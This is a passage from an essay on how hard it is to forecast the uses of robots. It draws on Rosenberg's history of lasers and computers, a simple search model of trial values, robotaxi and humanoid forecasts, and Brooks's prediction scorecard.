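A laser needs an optical fibre to carry telephone calls, and the fibres of the early 1960s weren't good enough. The first important use of optical fibres was in medical instruments for looking inside the body. In 1966 the best telephone cable across the Atlantic carried 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, installed in 1988, could carry 40,000, and those of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million. By then surgeons were repairing detached retinas with lasers and textile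 firms were cutting cloth with them. Someone who had predicted in 1960 exactly how good lasers would become would still have missed their use in telephony unless they had also predicted better fibres.

The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines, and for a long time people thought of it only as that. A series of improvements made it useful in textile mills and ironworks, then on railways and ships.

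Rosenberg argues that the uses of new technologies are hard to forecast because the technologies start out primitive, often depend on inventions that don't exist yet, and seem at first to be supplements to something familiar. People in the 1830s thought of railways as feeders for canals. Companies that sell humanoid robots as substitutes for workers in workplaces built for people may be making a similar mistake.

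Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, saw no large market for computers around 1949. Rosenberg judges him less harshly than most do, and thinks he was not far wrong about machines like the ENIAC, an early computer that had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a huge room. Watson failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. Anyone who dismisses household robots because of their success rates in 2026 risks the same mistake. But few technologies have improved as computers did, so it would be just as unwise to assume that robots will.

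Rosenberg chose his cases from innovations that became important, and he says that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. His cases are therefore evidence that successful technologies often had surprising uses, but they can't be used to estimate how often promising technologies turn out to have them.

### Inventions that users have to make

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave an account of why a few technologies, such as electricity, matter much more than others. They called these general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan's *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* lists three features of these technologies: people use them widely, they keep improving, and they make further inventions possible in the industries that adopt them.

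The need for further inventions makes forecasting hard. Electric generators went on sale in the early 1880s, but according to Rosenberg, only 25% of US factories used electric power by 1910, rising to 75% by 1930. Factories often had to redesign their layouts to gain much from electricity, and owners were reluctant to scrap buildings that still worked. The early adopters were mainly new industries building their first plants.

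A small factory that buys a robot is in a similar position. MicroFactory's robot needed jigs and a screw feeder as well as a good model, and each customer's product may need different ones. Better models make inventing such equipment more worthwhile, and more users give the model's maker a reason to improve it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that each side ignores how its work benefits the others, so all tend to invest too little and too late. A forecaster would have to predict what thousands of separate firms will invent, and when.

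Wide use is part of the definition of a general-purpose technology, so calling robots one is not evidence that they will find many uses. Industrial robots have been multipurpose for decades, yet most still go to a few industries.

Sometimes the company selling a technology also makes the invention that creates much of the demand for it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he failed to foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It flew 46 times in its first eight years and had reached 582 launches after another eight. SpaceX was the customer for about half of those, mostly to launch satellites for its internet service, Starlink. A survey of companies buying rocket launches in 2017 would have missed the largest buyer. The Falcon 9 is also an exception to Brooks's rule that hardware spreads slowly.

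### Premise 5 as a search

Physical Intelligence hopes to cut the cost of exploring new uses for robots. If each trial costs less, people can try more ideas, and the best one they find should be better.

How much better depends on how the values of possible uses are spread. Suppose they follow a Pareto distribution, in which most uses are worth little and a few are worth a great deal:

P(V > x) = (m/x)^α

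- V is the yearly value of a use after costs, and P(V > x) is the share of uses worth more than x.
- m is the value of the least valuable use.
- α is the exponent. The smaller it is, the more common very valuable uses are.

With α = 1.5, uses worth at least ten times as much are about 32 times as rare. The best of n trials will typically be worth about as much as the value that one use in n exceeds. Setting (m/x)^1.5 equal to 1/n gives

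x = m × n^(2/3)

If m is $10,000 a year, the best of 10 trials is worth about $46,000 a year and the best of 1,000 about $1 million. So if general models cut the cost of a trial to a hundredth, the same budget pays for 100 times as many trials, and the best use found is worth more than 21 times as much.

Nobody has measured how the values of robot uses are spread, so the 1.5 is only an assumption. The gain from 100 times as many trials is much smaller if very valuable uses are rarer:

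| How values are spread | Best of 10 trials | Best of 1,000 trials | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 4.6 | 100 | 21.5 times |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 2.2 | 10 | 4.6 times |
| Exponential, where large values die out quickly | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3 times |
| Even, up to a fixed maximum | 0.9 | 0.999 | 1.1 times |

The rows use different units, so only the gains are comparable. In the last row, ten trials are already enough to find almost everything worth finding, and premise 5 would add very little.

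The model also treats trials as random draws, whereas inventors try their most promising ideas first. After 60 years of industrial robots, they may already have found many of the best uses. But a robot that can handle cloth opens up tasks that nobody could try to automate before.

People must also be able to tell from a trial what a use is worth. A workshop owner whose robot fails half the time on the first afternoon may drop an idea that would have been profitable after a month of practice. If people keep only one good idea in ten after a poor first attempt, the effect is the same as running a tenth as many trials, and the best use they find is about a fifth as valuable. If fixtures and safety stay expensive, many uses that look good in a cheap trial are worth nothing.

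Medicine has something close to the search for new uses that Physical Intelligence wants. Once a drug is on sale, doctors can try it on other conditions. Rosenberg notes that beta blockers were introduced to treat two heart conditions and that doctors now use them for more than 20. Trying a robot on a new task can be harder because it may require a new fixture.

Even a forecaster who knew the exact distribution of values could not predict the value of the best use with much precision. With an exponent of 1.5 and 1,000 trials, the best use has an 80% chance of being worth between 57 and 448 times the minimum, almost an eightfold range. The very valuable uses that make searching worthwhile also make the result unpredictable. Rosenberg goes further. He writes that "ignorance" is a better word than "uncertainty" for what people knew about the eventual uses of the laser or the computer, because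 nobody had even a slightly informative set of probabilities.

The search model leaves out surprise. The best of 1,000 uses could be one that everybody had on their list from the start.

### Robotaxis

Self-driving cars provide the best test of robot forecasts, because many people made dated predictions that can now be checked. Brooks's scorecard includes a chart of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due to come true by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he judged that none had.

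Later forecasts were no better. In mid-2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company's robotaxis would be available to half the US population by the end of the year. In July 2026 they were operating in only a handful of cities in Texas and Florida, according to *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. Musk had called Tesla's technology "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to the city-by-city approach of Alphabet's Waymo. When analysts asked about the delay, a Tesla vice-president pointed out that regulations differ from city to city. A general model can reduce the engineering needed for each new place, but the company still has to obtain permits.

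Tesla has since been adding miles faster. By 3 September its cars had driven more than a million miles without a safety monitor on board, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By comparison, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone between July and September.

Waymo offered driverless rides in 14 cities by September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026), while Brooks had expected ten by the end of the year. Some of the 14 opened gradually, and in October Waymo announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now hail a car (*From the road*, 2026). Data from the state regulator, which are better evidence than a company's own announcements, show that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides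 Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

The demand forecast for robotaxis was therefore roughly right. People were already paying for taxis, and plenty of them will ride in one without a driver. The capability arrived years later than executives had promised, and the cost is still in doubt. Between July and September, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no rider, so a car drove about 8.2 miles for every 4.25-mile ride. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million over the same three months. That loss includes other businesses and the cost of Waymo's expansion, so a mature service might still make money.

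Much of that doubt is about how often robotaxis need human help. In January Brooks wrote that people believed they needed remote help every few miles. Hubbard's figures work out to one assisted stop every 206 miles, or about four per 100 rides. The true rate may lie in between if the regulator's count leaves out advice to moving cars.

Average demand for remote staff can also be much lower than peak demand. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for confirmation that the remote staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked intersections. A company has to employ enough remote staff for such days or accept that its cars will sometimes block traffic.

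### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks made his predictions on 1 January 2018 and has published his results every year since, which few forecasters do. Most of the predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year. This favours a pessimist, because such a prediction is correct whenever nothing happens.

Brooks's clearest miss was his prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks doesn't count it as a miss, because people help the cars remotely and the cars sometimes stop somewhere other than the rider's door. But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his mid-2026 update, he accepts remotely assisted cars when judging another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before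 2028. By that looser standard, his 2032 prediction was wrong.

He says his predictions were a little too optimistic overall. Several of the optimistic ones were about what people would buy or decide. He thought electric cars might reach 30% of US car sales as early as 2027, but in 2025 their share was below 8.5%. He expected a city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, but hardly any city has considered it. Expertise in robotics apparently helps less with predicting what customers and governments will do than with judging machines.

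### Household robots and humanoids

Levine's forecast for homes is more ambitious than anything Waymo has achieved. When Patel pressed him in 2025 for a median estimate of when a robot could run a household by itself, he settled on five years. He meant a robot that could take general instructions, such as dinner at six and laundry on Saturdays, and follow them for six months or a year.

Patel asked why robots wouldn't take as long to develop as self-driving cars, which Google began working on in 2009. Levine answered that machine perception is far better now, and that robots can learn from mistakes that would be too dangerous in a car, since breaking a dish does less harm than a crash. He also hoped that robots would be doing something useful for real customers within a year or two. Weave's laundry robots arguably did this by February 2026, though with remote human help.

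A robot that runs a house must be much more reliable than one that folds laundry with help. If a household robot does 20 chores a day and its owners tolerate one failure a week, it can fail only about 0.7% of the time. In September 2026, Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes, and it failed 44% of the time on three fairly forgiving chores. The failure rate would have to halve every eight or nine months to reach 0.7% by the end of 2030. That is possible, given the large improvement that training on human data had just produced, but an ordinary house also has many harder chores.

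Brooks, who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, predicted in 2018 that no robot able to get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, would go on sale before 2030, and no affordable one before 2035. In mid-2026 he thought even those dates might be too early, because nobody had shown such a robot in a laboratory. Figure's later test in rented homes is closer to such a demonstration than the film-set homes he complained about, although the rented homes were tidier than most. Brooks's and Levine's dates can both be right, because Levine's is a median for when the ability will exist and Brooks's is the earliest year for a product.

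Forecasts of the humanoid market have changed a lot in a short time. In early 2024 the bank Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of humanoid sales in 2035 from $6 billion to $38 billion, and quadrupled its estimate of shipments to 1.4 million robots. That works out to about $27,000 per robot. An important reason for the change was that manufacturing costs had fallen by 40%, when its analysts had expected 15% to 20%. In 2026 the average humanoid already sold for not much more than $27,000, but factory and warehouse use was still mostly experimental. The average is low partly because it includes small robots that can't do much physical work. Price is probably not the main thing keeping buyers away from the larger ones.

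Some executives' forecasts are much higher than the banks'. Brooks cites one who expects humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030, which would be roughly 13 million robots. He says no technology has ever spread nearly that fast. Others in the industry have become more cautious. Brooks quotes Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave, who compared today's humanoids to Apple's Newton, a hand-held computer that failed in the 1990s, and called them the right idea with technology that wasn't ready.

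### What wages and labour shortages predict

Many large uses of robots were obvious in advance, so the case for unpredictability is easy to overstate. Transport and logistics is the biggest category of professional service robots, and the number of people paid to move goods around warehouses made that easy to guess. Robotaxis were just as obvious. When employers already pay many people for a task, the wage bill shows roughly what a working robot could earn, and a labour shortage suggests that they would buy one soon. Task surveys like the one by Svanberg and colleagues add data on the accuracy each task requires. A company choosing its next product would do better with such data than with stories about the laser's unexpected uses.

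Wage data predict what would sell if it worked and was cheap enough. In care for old people, the need was clear, but that has not been enough to produce the robots. Brooks expected that the growing shortage of carers would push governments to fund the basic research, and that robots able to help someone out of bed and onto the toilet might exist by 2028. The shortage is as real as he thought, but the funding didn't follow, and he knows of no solid demonstration of a robot doing even one such task.

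Wage totals also leave out unpaid work, such as most family laundry. If a robot makes such work cheap, the market may be far larger than an estimate based on today's spending. Rosenberg gives the example of the video recorder, which its American pioneers thought of as equipment for television stations. Counting the stations would have measured that tiny market accurately but left out households. Japanese companies made thousands of small improvements that lowered the price and lengthened the recordings, and sold the machines to households.

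The evidence suggests that wage data will be the better guide for the next several years, since most of the robots that earn money in 2026 do jobs that were widely expected. Premise 5 concerns a longer period, in which small firms and hobbyists can try ideas that no wage survey would suggest. If the largest category of service robots in 2036 is one that the federation's 2025 yearbook doesn't list, the wage data will have failed to predict it. If the largest category is still transport and logistics, cheap trials will have mattered less than Physical Intelligence hopes.
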